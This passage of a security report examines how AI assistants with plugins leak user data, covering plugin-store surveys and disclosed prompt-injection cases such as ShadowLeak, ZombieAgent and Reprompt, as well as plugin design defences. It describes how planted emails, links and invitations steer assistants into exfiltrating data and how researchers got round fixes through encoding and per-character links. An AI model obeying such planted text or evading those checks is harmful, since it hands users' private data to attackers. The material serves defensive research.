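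### Two surveys of the ChatGPT plugin store

Iqbal and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in the 268 plugins of June 2023 and a few later ones. They read every manifest and list of requests by hand, then installed and tested the suspicious plugins. They used the results to build a taxonomy of what plugins, users and the platform could do to one another, revising it whenever they found something new. The table lists an attacker's main possible goals and, for each, the number of plugins capable of related risky behaviour.

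| Between | Attacker's goal | Plugins |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Take over the user's computer | 2 |
| Plugin and user | Take over the user's account with another service | 27 |
| Plugin and user | Collect too much personal data | 35 |
| Plugin and user | Manipulate the user | 37 |
| Plugin and platform | Take over the ChatGPT session | 6 |
| Plugin and plugin | Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
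| Plugin and plugin | Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |

The platform can also be the attacker, for example by keeping the data that a plugin returns. The researchers found no example plugins for some of these goals, which is unsurprising because the misconduct would take place inside OpenAI.

These are counts of opportunities for attack, not of attacks. Iqbal and colleagues attacked nobody and could not inspect the plugin makers' servers. They found two copies of a plugin called Upskillr, with the same code but different developers. The second developer's server didn't respond, so they couldn't tell whether that copy was a trap or a mistake. When they reported their findings, OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. That may well have been true, but most of the risks in the table fall on users.

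The second survey is larger and more automated. Yan, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem*, collected 1,038 plugins between November 2023 and April 2024. They took the web address of each plugin's legal document and replaced its ending with the standard location of a manifest. When this returned a manifest, they compared it with the plugin's store page and sent requests to the plugin's server from outside ChatGPT. They repeated the checks on 9 April 2024, the day OpenAI closed the store.

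| What the researchers counted | First count | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifests that anyone could open | 368 | 282 |
| Plugins whose name, description or legal link differed between the store and the manifest | 69 | 61 |
| Plugins without a login whose servers answered outsiders | 141 | 89 |
| Plugins with a login whose servers answered outsiders anyway | 24 | 17 |
| Plugins whose servers answered outsiders who used a token from the manifest | 8 | 5 |

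The paper's introduction describes the 368 plugins as at risk of leaking developer credentials, such as keys, tokens and server locations, but the researchers confirmed a working token in only 8 cases. An open manifest reveals the server's location and sometimes contains a token. OpenAI itself required developers to put the manifest at a fixed address on their own domain, although it wanted parts of the file kept from users. In 2023, Iqbal's team had downloaded all the manifests from the store.

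Yan and colleagues add the last three rows together to get 173 plugins with broken access control, just over half of the 332 whose servers they tested. Most of the 173 required no login. Ren (2024), in *Security study based on the Chatgpt plugin system*, reproduces OpenAI's sample manifest for a to-do list, in which the type of login is "none", so these developers were following an official example. If a weather service answers strangers, its maker may have to pay for their requests, but no user loses any privacy. A server that holds people's documents could expose them. Yan and colleagues counted any meaningful reply, private or not, so their total doesn't show how many servers gave away users' data. The 24 servers that required a login but answered without one are more worrying.

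The 69 mismatches involve 34 names, 27 legal links and 8 descriptions. Some may be due to neglect, and others may be attempts to move up the store's alphabetical list by starting the name with several As. The descriptions matter most for privacy, because the text a user relies on when installing a plugin differs from the text the model relies on when using it.

The method missed any manifest that was not at the expected address, so the other 670 plugins may include more cases of each fault. It also could not show what the model sent to a plugin during a conversation, which is where Iqbal's team found some of its clearest leaks. The improvement by April 2024 is hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues had reported the faults only to OpenAI, which said they were outside its scope, and they don't know whether OpenAI told the developers. Some developers may have fixed their servers, and others may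 have switched them off because the store was closing.

### What happened to the faults afterwards

After the plugin store closed, Yan and colleagues found 417 of the 1,038 plugins available again as custom GPTs, and 41 of these still had servers that responded to requests from outsiders.

Excessive data collection also carried over from plugins to custom GPTs. In May 2024, Wu and colleagues gathered 119,274 custom GPTs and the 4,592 actions in them. They used a language model to sort the actions' descriptions of the data they requested into 145 types, which it did correctly about 92% of the time. Half of the actions collected five or more types of data, and a fifth collected ten or more. One advertising service appeared in 3.5% of the GPTs that had actions, which would let it track a person across GPTs.

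Among GPTs with actions, 9.1% had one that collected credentials, although OpenAI forbids it. Most of these collected keys or tokens that give a program access to another service, and only 0.7% of GPTs had an action that asked for a password. A leaked key can do as much damage as a leaked password if it opens an important account, but the user can usually cancel it without changing anything else.

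Users would have had trouble learning any of this from the privacy policies. Wu and colleagues used an automatic comparison of what each action collected with what its policy disclosed, and found that only 5.8% of actions clearly disclosed their practices. In a manual check, about one in seven of the inconsistencies it flagged was wrong. Their comparison is probably the nearest later equivalent of Yan's 69 mismatches, but the tests differ, so the results can't show whether the problem grew or shrank.

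Like Iqbal's team, Wu and colleagues relied mainly on descriptions, so they could have missed data that an action collects only when it runs. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) also recorded the data the GPT's web page sent out. It reports that OpenAI does not regulate what outside services collect through custom GPTs, and that these services typically don't volunteer this to users.

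Plugins still share one context window by design. ChatGPT apps, which OpenAI launched in October 2025, share a single conversation with the user and with each other, and Wang and colleagues counted 888 of them in May 2026, up from 122 in December. Once a user connects an app, the model can call it in any chat, even if the user hasn't added it to that chat. Custom GPTs rarely had this problem on a large scale. In Wu's data, 90.9% of the GPTs with actions had only one, and by my arithmetic about 5% had actions that connected to more than one outside service. Someone who connects a dozen apps to ChatGPT can bring far more companies into one conversation than a typical custom GPT did.

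Wang and colleagues studied how the apps work and grow but not how much personal data they request, so we can't tell from their study whether apps collect as much as the older actions did. OpenAI reviews apps before listing them, but reviewers can't see everything an app will do, because some apps write the text they send to the model while running.

Each ChatGPT app is also an MCP server that its developer hosts, and the best recent evidence on access control covers MCP servers in general. The first version of the protocol, in November 2024, did not require servers to check who was connecting, since developers mostly ran them on their own computers. Later versions added OAuth-based rules as people began to run servers on the open internet. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 such servers. Of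 these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in, 29% relied on a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations and didn't appear to hold anything sensitive, so the first figure is less alarming than it looks. But one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could look up more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses, without deceiving a model or even using one. Broken access control has clearly persisted, but these surveys don't show whether it has become more or less common, because Yan's team counted plugins in a store and Zhou's counted whatever was visible on the internet.

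*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 MCP servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, a figure that includes any server that uses a fixed key instead. On the same definition, the figure from Zhou's survey is about 70%. The remaining gap may come from how the two teams found their servers and which ones they could test. The tests also found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, some of which let an outsider send commands to a server's database. Within three days, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared. The paper takes this as a sign of hasty deployment without security review, though short-lived test servers would produce the same pattern.

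Using OAuth doesn't guarantee security either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it, and every one had at least one flaw. The most common kind, found in 96.6% of them, involved the feature that lets new programs register with the server automatically. Many of the flaws could expose private data or let an attacker take over an account, but some of the attacks require a victim to open a malicious link. The researchers included only servers with automatic registration that they could test from start to finish, and excluded 316 because strict company controls blocked access. The sample therefore probably leaves out better-protected servers, and the true share with a flaw may be lower. However, the servers that remained were the ones an outsider could reach.

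## How a deceived assistant leaks data through its plugins

A server that checks logins properly can still leak data through an assistant. When Ines's assistant fetches a message from her mail provider, it uses the access she gave it, so the provider treats the request as legitimate and answers it. An outsider who can steer the assistant can use that access without knowing her password or exploiting a flaw in the server.

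### The three conditions

This kind of leak can happen only when untrusted content reaches the model, the model can read private data, and an outbound channel is open. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", a term the security company Varonis also uses in *RovoBlast* (2026). OpenAI uses a similar pair of terms from older security engineering. An attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link.

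Suppose a stranger sends Ines an email that looks like a supplier's query about an invoice. When she makes her usual morning request, the assistant reads the email along with the others, which meets the first condition. Text in the email directs the assistant to the message with the salary figures. The assistant can open that message because she linked the whole mailbox, which meets the second. It then requests a web page whose address contains the figures, so the server that receives the request can read them. Nothing appears in Ines's sent folder, and the summary of her morning's mail may look normal.

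If the assistant couldn't open web pages, send messages or create shared events, the figures would stay in her own chat. If she hadn't linked the mailbox, the attacker could get only what was in the conversation or in the assistant's memory of earlier ones. Even when all three conditions are met, the model may still refuse, and OpenAI says this is why most of the attempts it knows of against ChatGPT fail.

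### An email that posed as office routine

OpenAI's article of March 2026 describes a successful email attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up on a restructuring and lists a few dull tasks, such as finishing some job descriptions. One task is to find an employee's name and address in the mailbox. The attacker adds that the recipient's assistant has permission to submit these details to a compliance system, which is really the attacker's server. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source about a new-employee process.

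The researchers worked for the security company Radware. Radware's *ShadowLeak* contains the same email and the same user request, so the two accounts describe one case. The target was Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Radware gives a success rate of 100% in repeated tests, while OpenAI gives 50%. Neither company says how many tests it ran. Radware sent OpenAI a more reliable version of the email one day after its first report, so the two figures may refer to different versions. An attacker can't normally choose what the user asks, and the request behind both figures suited the attacker very well because it told the assistant to read everything on the planted email's subject.

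Of Cialdini's seven principles, the email relies most on authority. Phishers usually claim authority for themselves, but this writer claimed that the assistant already had authority that only the user could have granted. The writer used commitment by mentioning materials that the recipient had supposedly flagged at a meeting the week before, which makes the task look already under way. The writer used scarcity by setting an end-of-day deadline and warning that the report would otherwise be deficient. The friendly greeting and collegial tone draw a little on liking and unity. The writer also reassured the assistant that the data was public and the page safe to open, a tactic that fits none of the seven principles but is common in fraud. The writer never asked the assistant to play a character.

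Radware's first attempts, a plain request and then a claim that the user had asked for the transfer, both failed. According to the researchers, convincing the model that the task was legitimate was easier than getting it to open a suspicious address. They learned what tools it had by asking it, and they studied the fragments of its reasoning that the product displayed. The last obstacle was that the assistant wouldn't put personal details into an address until the researchers had it convert them into a meaningless-looking string, supposedly to protect them. Radware explains that the lower layer of the system then received only a harmless-looking string. That is plausible, though outsiders can't inspect that layer. If it is right, a filter that searches outgoing text for names and addresses offers little protection when the model can rewrite the text first.

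### Six disclosed cases

ShadowLeak was one of several such disclosures in 2025 and 2026. Radware followed it with ZombieAgent, and Varonis found RovoBlast and Reprompt. Miggo Security found the flaw in Google's Gemini, and Aaron Costello of AppOmni found the one in the business software ServiceNow. The table lists the cases roughly in the order that researchers found or published them.

| Case | Way in | Data reached | Way out | What the user did | Fix |
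|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT, 2025) | Email | An employee's name and address in Gmail | A web address that the assistant opened | Asked for research on the day's emails | Early August 2025 |
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT, 2025–26) | Email or shared file | Connected mail and files, chat history, saved memories | A series of ready-made web addresses | Asked for help with Gmail, or shared the file | 16 December 2025 |
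| ServiceNow agents (late 2025) | Support ticket | Data from another person's ticket | Email sent by a second agent | Ran an agent that read the ticket | Warning to customers only |
| Reprompt (Microsoft Copilot Personal, January 2026) | Link that filled in a prompt | Name, location, past conversation | Web addresses that Copilot opened | Clicked the link | January 2026 |
| Gemini calendar (January 2026) | Calendar invitation | Private meetings | A new calendar event | Asked about the day's schedule | Fixed after the report |
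| RovoBlast (Atlassian, August 2026) | Link that filled in a prompt | Company data in Atlassian and connected services | A built-in browsing agent | Clicked the link | Fixed after the report |

Researchers call several of these attacks "zero-click" because the victim never has to click on anything the attacker sent, though he still has to use his assistant. In the Gemini case, the text planted in the invitation had no effect until the user asked an innocent question about his meetings. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that Gemini then summarised his private meetings on a particular day, wrote the summary into the description of a new event and gave him a harmless reply.

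Few of the attackers needed a pretext as elaborate as Radware's. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, the instructions in the invitation were ones that any user might plausibly give, and only their origin made them harmful. A filter that searches for suspicious phrases would find little in them. In ServiceNow, the planted line was blunt and gave no reason. Varonis says Rovo, Atlassian's workplace assistant, needed little or no coaxing. OpenAI's statement that the most effective attacks resemble social engineering may therefore hold mainly for assistants whose makers have already trained them to refuse cruder attacks.

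In RovoBlast and Reprompt, the attacker's text reached the model as though the user had typed it. The targeted assistants accepted links that opened them with a question already filled in, as many AI services do. When a logged-in victim clicked such a link, the assistant began following the attacker's instructions. Rovo gave no warning and asked for no confirmation. OpenAI's order of authority would not help here, because the text arrives with the user's authority instead of none. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would obey, because only the platform can tell that the text came from a link.

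Attackers get data out in more varied ways than they get in, and a shared calendar is an easy route to overlook. Miggo says that the new event was visible to the attacker "in many enterprise calendar configurations", so the leak depended on how each company had set up sharing. SecurityWeek's report omits this condition.

The ServiceNow leak involved several agents. One reads support tickets, another looks up customer records, and another can send email. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* recounts a test in which Costello put an instruction into a ticket, and the agent that read it called on the others to carry it out. An administrator who checked only the first agent's abilities might have concluded that it could not send anything out. The agents also act with the permissions of whoever started them, often an administrator, so someone who is allowed only to file a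 ticket could do far more through them. ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as designed. It updated its documentation and emailed its customers about the risk, but the agents can still call on one another by default.

Disconnecting an assistant from the internet doesn't necessarily stop it from leaking data. Varonis mentions its own earlier finding, SearchLeak, in which the assistant couldn't reach the internet but data escaped through trusted services and the browser's behaviour. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, that attack combined an injection with two conventional software flaws, one of them in Bing. It reached emails, calendar data and files in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

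### A repair and the way around it

OpenAI responded to ShadowLeak by restricting how ChatGPT handles web addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* explains that ChatGPT would now open an address only exactly as it had received it. This stopped the assistant from adding stolen details to a link.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the company got past this rule. The attacker's email supplied a set of complete links, one for each letter and digit, and the assistant opened them in the order that spelled out the data. Because it never altered a link, it did not break the rule. This is slow, since a forty-character home address takes about forty requests, but a program can easily make that many. Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025. Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI, reproduced it four days later, and OpenAI fixed it on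 16 December, 81 days after the report.

The second repair, described in the press report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, stops ChatGPT from opening a link from an email unless the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it in the chat. This restricts where data can go, so it addresses the cause better than the first repair, which restricted only how the assistant could write the data.

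Radware also made the leak last beyond one conversation. ChatGPT has a memory feature, which stores facts about the user and brings them into later chats. OpenAI had barred the assistant from using memory in a chat after it had used a connector, but still allowed it to use memory first and a connector afterward. A malicious file that the user shared once could add a standing rule to memory that made ChatGPT read the attacker's email before answering each new message. In another demonstration, the researchers altered a stored medical history so that the assistant gave harmful advice. That attack needs no outbound channel, so removing one of the three conditions prevents leaks but not every kind of damage.

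In a third demonstration, the assistant sent the attacker the email addresses it found in the inbox, and his server mailed the same message to each address. In Ines's case, the message would go to her contacts, some of whom probably have assistants too.

### What plugins add

An attacker can get private data out of an assistant that has no plugins. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, that started with a single click on a genuine Microsoft link. The attacker's server then kept sending Copilot questions, each based on the last answer, even if the victim closed the chat. Copilot's safeguard for removing sensitive data from outgoing requests checked only the first one, so the researchers had Copilot make each request twice.

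The steps that Varonis published obtained the user's name, local time and location, what Copilot had learned about him, and a summary of his last conversation. Copilot already had all of this information, but it can be sensitive, for example if the user has been asking about an illness. Varonis also suggests that an attacker could ask which files the user had opened that day, but it doesn't show an answer.

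About seven months later, Varonis used the same entry method again in RovoBlast, an attack on Atlassian's assistant Rovo. Rovo connects to more than 50 outside platforms, including Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. Varonis learned what Rovo could reach partly by asking it. This is weak evidence, because models often describe their own abilities wrongly, but Atlassian's catalogue of connectors supports the answer. With the same single click, the attacker could go after a company's documents and messages instead of one person's chats.

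Plugins also let strangers send text to the assistant without the user clicking anything. Anyone can send Ines an email or an invitation, whereas the attacker in Reprompt had to persuade his victim to follow a link. Plugins can also provide ways to send data out, such as the calendar event in the Gemini case. But the underlying weakness, that the model follows text it shouldn't, doesn't depend on plugins, and a built-in browser is enough to send data out.

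Attacks of this kind are about as old as plugins. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A New Era in LLM Security*, built a website whose text took control of GPT-4 when a user had it read the page through a web plugin. In one test, the text made GPT-4 call a second plugin, which put the chat history into a document. OpenAI had required the user's confirmation for such actions, but GPT-4 accepted a statement on the page that the user agreed. In the full attack, having GPT-4 read the page was enough to send the user's chat history to the researchers' server as part of an image's address.

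OpenAI was already checking outgoing addresses, but the researchers got past the check by making sure that the address appeared in the conversation before ChatGPT displayed the image. Almost two years later, ZombieAgent exploited much the same assumption, that an address already in the conversation is safe. That assumption fails when an attacker can write into the conversation and put their own addresses there.

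### Demonstrations and real victims

All six cases in the table were researchers' demonstrations, as was the 2024 attack, and none of the researchers' reports names a victim. The only contrary claim comes from a database of AI incidents, where OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) says that thefts occurred before OpenAI's fix. That summary is labeled as machine-written, and Radware's own report mentions no thefts, so the software most likely misreported a demonstration as a real theft.

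OpenAI comes closest to describing real attacks. It says that most of the attacks it sees "developed against ChatGPT" try to get the assistant to pass on secrets from a conversation, and that in "rare cases" the assistant is convinced. It doesn't say how many there were, or whether criminals or researchers were behind them. None of these accounts includes a confirmed theft from a named victim through a deceived assistant's plugins.

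Data theft through a deceived assistant would be hard to notice. In ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's computers, so neither the victim's device nor his employer's network would have recorded it. In the ServiceNow case, the agents' activity resembled ordinary work. In Reprompt, the first prompt didn't reveal what the attacker would ask for later. The platforms have the best records, which outsiders can't examine.

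The companies that disclosed these flaws also sell protection against them, and Radware's report invites readers to try its product. This is a reason to be careful with success rates that nobody else has checked, but there is little reason to doubt that the attacks worked, since Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent, Google confirmed the Gemini flaw and Microsoft confirmed that it had patched Copilot. The six flaws are also only a selection, as The Hacker News listed similar weaknesses in Claude Cowork, Notion AI, Slack AI and several other products in January 2026.

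### Leaks of an application's own instructions

The data in these cases belonged to the user or the user's employer. A user can also attack an application's developer by extracting the system prompt that turns a general model into a travel planner or a tutor. All three conditions hold in almost every such application, because the user can write to the model, the system prompt is always in the context window, and the reply goes straight back to the user.

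Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe and Coze. They sent every application attack queries published by security communities, repeating each query ten times. The share of applications that leaked ranged from 81.0% on one platform to 93.5% on another. In total, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (89%) leaked.

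Developers don't publish their system prompts, so the researchers had to work out which outputs were genuine. They asked the developer where they could. Otherwise, they required consistent content in at least seven of the ten replies, and two people then had to agree. This test is sensible but imperfect, because a model might invent similar plausible instructions each time if the application's name reveals its purpose.

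Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, which would let a competitor copy it. Fewer contained anything more sensitive:

| What the leaked instructions contained | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Details of tools and workflows | 5.1% | 54 |
| Material from private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| The developer's name, phone number, email or home address | 2.9% | 31 |
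| Keys and other access secrets | 1.6% | 17 |
| The platform's own rules against attacks | 0.8% | 9 |

The keys are the most serious of these. One popular travel planner had a key for a map service in its instructions so the model could call the service as a plugin. Anyone who extracted the instructions could then use the key at the developer's expense, without needing the assistant again.

About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions that forbade disclosure. Yang and colleagues couldn't read the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak, so such instructions may have protected some of them. But even if all 136 had such instructions, about 553 of the 689 applications with them, or 80%, would have leaked anyway. The instructions therefore protected at most one in five of the applications that had them against these queries.

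Yang and colleagues looked for the reason in the attention that three small open-weight models give to earlier tokens as they write. They measured

DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

where A_def is the average attention that the reply gives to the tokens of the prohibition, and A_adv the average it gives to the attacker's query. The ratio tended to be lower when an attack succeeded, and the difference was already there at the first token of the reply. On its own, this is only a correlation. The researchers then added a short sequence of trained, non-verbal tokens after the prohibition to draw attention back to it. This matched the protection of the strongest existing defences and kept the applications more useful, by over 33% on average. However, they also trained the added tokens directly to produce refusals, so the improvement can't be credited to attention alone.

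It is unclear how often these attackers claimed or assigned a role. Yang and colleagues built a separate benchmark for testing defences and grouped its attacks by origin and technique, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions or using text optimised by a program. No group consists of role claims, so the results can't show how much these contribute. Role claims may not matter much here. A leading detector of prompt injection caught only 38.3% of the attacks, and the researchers say this is because attempts to extract instructions often contain no obvious attempt to take over the model.

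Some developers try to prevent such leaks by not letting the assistant chat. The Hacker News describes an assistant that could only carry out actions for the user, but the security company Praetorian still extracted its instructions by having it encode them and enter them into form fields. Leaked instructions can also help with the other kind of leak, because they often name the assistant's tools. Yang and colleagues cite a reported flaw in Windsurf, an assistant for programmers, in which an attacker could use information from the prompt to abuse a web-reading tool and send out confidential configuration files.

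## Plugin design choices that raise or lower the risk of a leak

A plugin's developer can't make the model behind an assistant harder to deceive, but they decide how much data a deceived assistant can reach and where it can send that data. Suppose the developer of Ines's mailbox plugin built it the quickest way. The plugin gives the model one general operation for reading, searching and sending. With it, the model can open every message she has ever received and write anything to any address, and the plugin returns emails exactly as strangers wrote them. The developer can rewrite the plugin's description at any time and keeps a copy of everything that passes through their server. All of this is enabled as soon as she installs the plugin.

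OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software makers, advises developers on assistants with too much power. The maintainers of MCP publish rules for their protocol, and OpenAI and Anthropic set conditions for plugins in their directories. This advice is mostly sensible, but hardly any of it is based on measurement. The evidence consists of demonstrated attacks, surveys of faults and some arithmetic. None of the advice cites a test that compared leaks before and after changing one feature of a plugin's design.

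### How much the plugin can reach

When Ines links her mailbox, the plugin gets a token with scopes, the permissions that determine what it can do in her account. If the scope covers the whole mailbox, a planted email that arrived this morning can get the assistant to open a letter her doctor sent two years ago. If it covers only one thread or today's mail, the plugin can't retrieve the older letter, even if the planted email manipulates the assistant. A narrow scope also limits the damage if someone steals the token. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore recommends starting with a few low-risk permissions and asking for more when the user first needs them.

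Each later request for access interrupts the user, and a plugin with narrow access can't answer a question about last year's contract. Some mail services may not offer permission to read only a single thread. The developer's server then has to enforce that limit itself while holding a token for the whole mailbox. The limit stops a deceived assistant from reading other threads, but it doesn't stop someone who breaks into the server.

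The Model Context Protocol guide lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. But when a server doesn't specify which scopes it needs, the guide says the assistant's software should request all the published ones, on the grounds that the user can decide on the consent screen. Claude has a similar fallback, and Anthropic acknowledges that the resulting permissions may be broader than the plugin needs. Developers can avoid these excess permissions by naming the narrow scope explicitly.

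The second choice is whether one plugin should both read and send. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes almost exactly Ines's situation. A developer wants an assistant to summarise incoming mail but picks a plugin that can also send it, and a malicious email makes the assistant forward private messages to the attacker. OWASP suggests using a plugin that can only read, giving it a read-only token, or having the user press "send" on every message. The first two differ because a plugin without a sending operation may still hold a token that allows sending, which a thief could use directly. With a read-only token, the mail provider refuses to send anything, even if the plugin's code has a fault.

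Anthropic's review checklist rejects any single operation that can both read and change data, and OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require a separate operation for each thing the model can do. This lets the platform ask Ines before a message goes out without asking her before every read, but the model still has both operations in the same conversation. Two separate plugins would protect her better because she could install only the reader. Someone who wants both would have to install and authorise two plugins, which is a small inconvenience.

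Even a plugin that only reads data can contribute to a leak. In a blog post on labels for operations, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) point out that the risk depends on everything connected in a session, since users routinely combine plugins from several developers. A mail reader and a web browser together meet all three conditions for a leak, although neither plugin meets all three alone.

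### How much a request can carry

Kayak's old plugin declared the flight's origin as a plain string, so the model could put any text there. A list of airport codes would have served the same purpose without allowing other text. OpenAI now tells developers to keep inputs narrow and tied to the task, and forbids fields that collect conversation history "just in case". A fixed list also makes inputs easier for the server to check, because ordinary software can easily reject a value that isn't on the list but can't reliably spot a disguised secret like the one in ShadowLeak.

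A little arithmetic shows how much a fixed list helps. Information comes in bits, and a choice among k permitted values carries at most log₂(k) of them. Over n calls, the most that can get out is

C = n · log₂(k)

Suppose Ines's plugin may answer routine emails without asking her, but only with one of four standard replies: yes, no, please suggest another date, or an answer will follow. Each reply can carry 2 bits, and the server allows ten replies a day, so they can carry 20 bits a day. A single free-text field of 2,000 characters has room for an email of over 300 words. If it accepts the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, it can carry 2,000 × log₂(95), or about 13,140 bits. Leaking that much through standard replies would take 6,570 of them, or 657 days.

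A twenty-bit limit prevents the theft of whole documents, but short secrets can still get out. Twenty bits can distinguish 1,048,576 possibilities, which is enough to cover any salary at a small theatre or any six-digit login code.

The formula also understates the leak if k leaves out something the attacker can observe. If an attacker sends ten emails and some go unanswered, silence counts as a fifth value and the total rises to 23.2 bits. The order of ten replies could leak as many as 21.8 more bits, because there are 3,628,800 possible orders. Sending all the day's replies together in the evening would remove the information in their order. It would also make a stolen login code useless, since these codes usually expire within minutes.

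A fixed list of values limits the size of a leak only if the number of calls is also limited. The ready-made web addresses in ZombieAgent amounted to a list of 36 values. Each address the assistant opened could leak about 5.2 bits, and there was no limit on how many it could open.

The Model Context Protocol's specification, *Tools* (2026), requires servers to limit how often the model can call an operation. OWASP also recommends such limits, though only as a way to reduce damage. Neither gives a number, but a developer who can tolerate a leak of b bits a day can use the formula to set a daily limit of b / log₂(k) calls. The server has to enforce the limit, because the model may ignore one that is only written in the plugin's description. Ten replies a day are too few for a busy office, and four standard answers will sometimes be wrong or rude.

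All this applies only to requests that an attacker can observe. The flight's origin goes to Kayak, so an outside attacker can't use it to extract data unless Kayak's server passes it on. The same limit still restricts how much Kayak can learn about Ines by accident.

### Who chooses the recipient

If a plugin lets the model fill in the address of an outgoing message, an attacker can plant text that supplies the address. Restricting the plugin to replying to whoever wrote first does not prevent the leak, because the attacker sent the first message.

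It works better if Ines chooses the recipient. She could keep a list of approved contacts and have the server refuse to write to anyone else, or she could pick the recipient on a screen that the model can't fill in. The screen matters because the model can be fooled about consent. In the 2024 attack through a web plugin, GPT-4 accepted a page's statement that the user had agreed. Restricting recipients also doesn't require recognising secrets in the text. OpenAI's second repair to ChatGPT similarly restricted which addresses the assistant could open.

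The assistant can't answer a new supplier until Ines approves the address, and an approved contact may have lost control of his account. People can also start approving requests out of habit. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and prefer technical barriers.

### What the plugin sends back

A plugin that returns emails in full puts any text an attacker wrote in them into the context window. It can instead return separate fields, such as the time of arrival and whether the sender is an approved contact. A date or a yes-or-no value cannot contain an instruction. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a developer declare the structure of a response in advance and requires the server to follow it.

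Structured output protects only through fields that allow just a few kinds of value. A field declared as text accepts any text, including a command. A stranger who sends an email writes its subject line as well as its body, and even the sender's display name can hold a sentence. For compatibility with older software, the specification also recommends returning the same data a second time as ordinary text.

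Ordinary software can fill in some of those fields, such as an email's time of arrival, but deciding whether a message is an invoice or a complaint takes something closer to a language model, which planted text can also manipulate. If this second model has no plugins and can return only one of five categories, an attacker can make it choose the wrong category but can't make it pass on an instruction. The drawback is that Ines's assistant can no longer tell her what an email says.

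Developers can also design plugins to return less of the user's data. OpenAI asks that responses contain only what the request needs, without session numbers or logging details. Anthropic tells developers in its checklist not to return a full database when the user asked for a summary. This matters most when several plugins share one conversation, because the model can't copy data it never received into a request to another company. Neither platform has published figures on how much of a response is usually unnecessary.

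### Descriptions that change after the review

If developers can change a plugin's description after it passes review, they can submit a harmless version and later add an instruction to send copies of every email to another operation. Security specialists call this a rug pull.

MCP allows a server to change its list of operations and recommends that it notify the assistant's software when it does. A server may have legitimate reasons for a change, such as adding a feature or hiding an operation from users who lack permission for it. OpenAI took a stricter approach in 2023, when it announced that it would remove plugins that changed. But Iqbal and colleagues thought that OpenAI didn't fully enforce its restrictions, based on online anecdotes and some developers' experience.

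Today's directories rely on rules about content. OpenAI doesn't allow a general-purpose operation that hides other operations from its reviewers. Anthropic's policy (2026) forbids descriptions that direct Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere, and says that reviews continue after listing. OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Secure MCP Server Development* (2026) calls for cryptographic signatures, according to a summary by Cyber Compliance Watch. These let software detect whether someone has altered a description since its author signed it. A signature doesn't show that the description is harmless, because a dishonest developer can sign a harmful one. Signatures help more if the platform also refuses a new version until a reviewer or the user has accepted it, though this delays honest corrections, including security fixes.

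### Whose access the server uses

A developer can save work by giving the plugin's server one account that can fetch every user's mail. The server alone must then keep users' mail separate, and a single mistake can show one user a colleague's messages. If each user has a separate token, the mail provider also checks every request and refuses access to anything outside that user's mailbox.

The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) require a server to accept only tokens issued for it and forbid it to forward the tokens it receives to another service. If several services accept the same token, someone who steals it from one can use it at the others, and the records may show the wrong program as the source of a request. Separate tokens require a login process and secure storage, which developers often get wrong. Every server that used OAuth in the tests by Zhou's team had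 at least one flaw. A shared key is simpler but can expose far more at once, and the instructions of the travel planner in Yang's study contained one.

A valid token doesn't prove that a particular request is allowed. MCP servers don't remember earlier calls, so when a task takes several steps, the server gives the model an identifier to send back later. If a mailbox server opened any saved search whose identifier it received, an attacker could try to open other people's searches by guessing their identifiers. The Model Context Protocol guide says holding an identifier must never count as proof of identity. It recommends storing each identifier with a user ID taken from the verified token, so the server can refuse anyone else who presents it.

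OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* guide similarly tells developers to enforce scopes on every call and to check every input, including input from the model. It also suggests reviewing descriptions to discourage misuse, with "Do not use to delete records" as an example. Such a sentence may prevent some honest mistakes but is a weak barrier against an attacker. In Yang's study, most of the applications whose instructions forbade disclosure leaked those instructions anyway, though the attackers were after the instructions, not a deletion.

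Server checks take the developer some work and add almost none for the user. In Yan's survey, 24 plugins that required a login answered requests without one because their servers didn't enforce it. But when a deceived assistant requests Ines's mail with her own token, the request passes every identity check. Only limits that would also apply to Ines, such as a date range or a list of approved contacts, can stop it.

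### What the developer keeps

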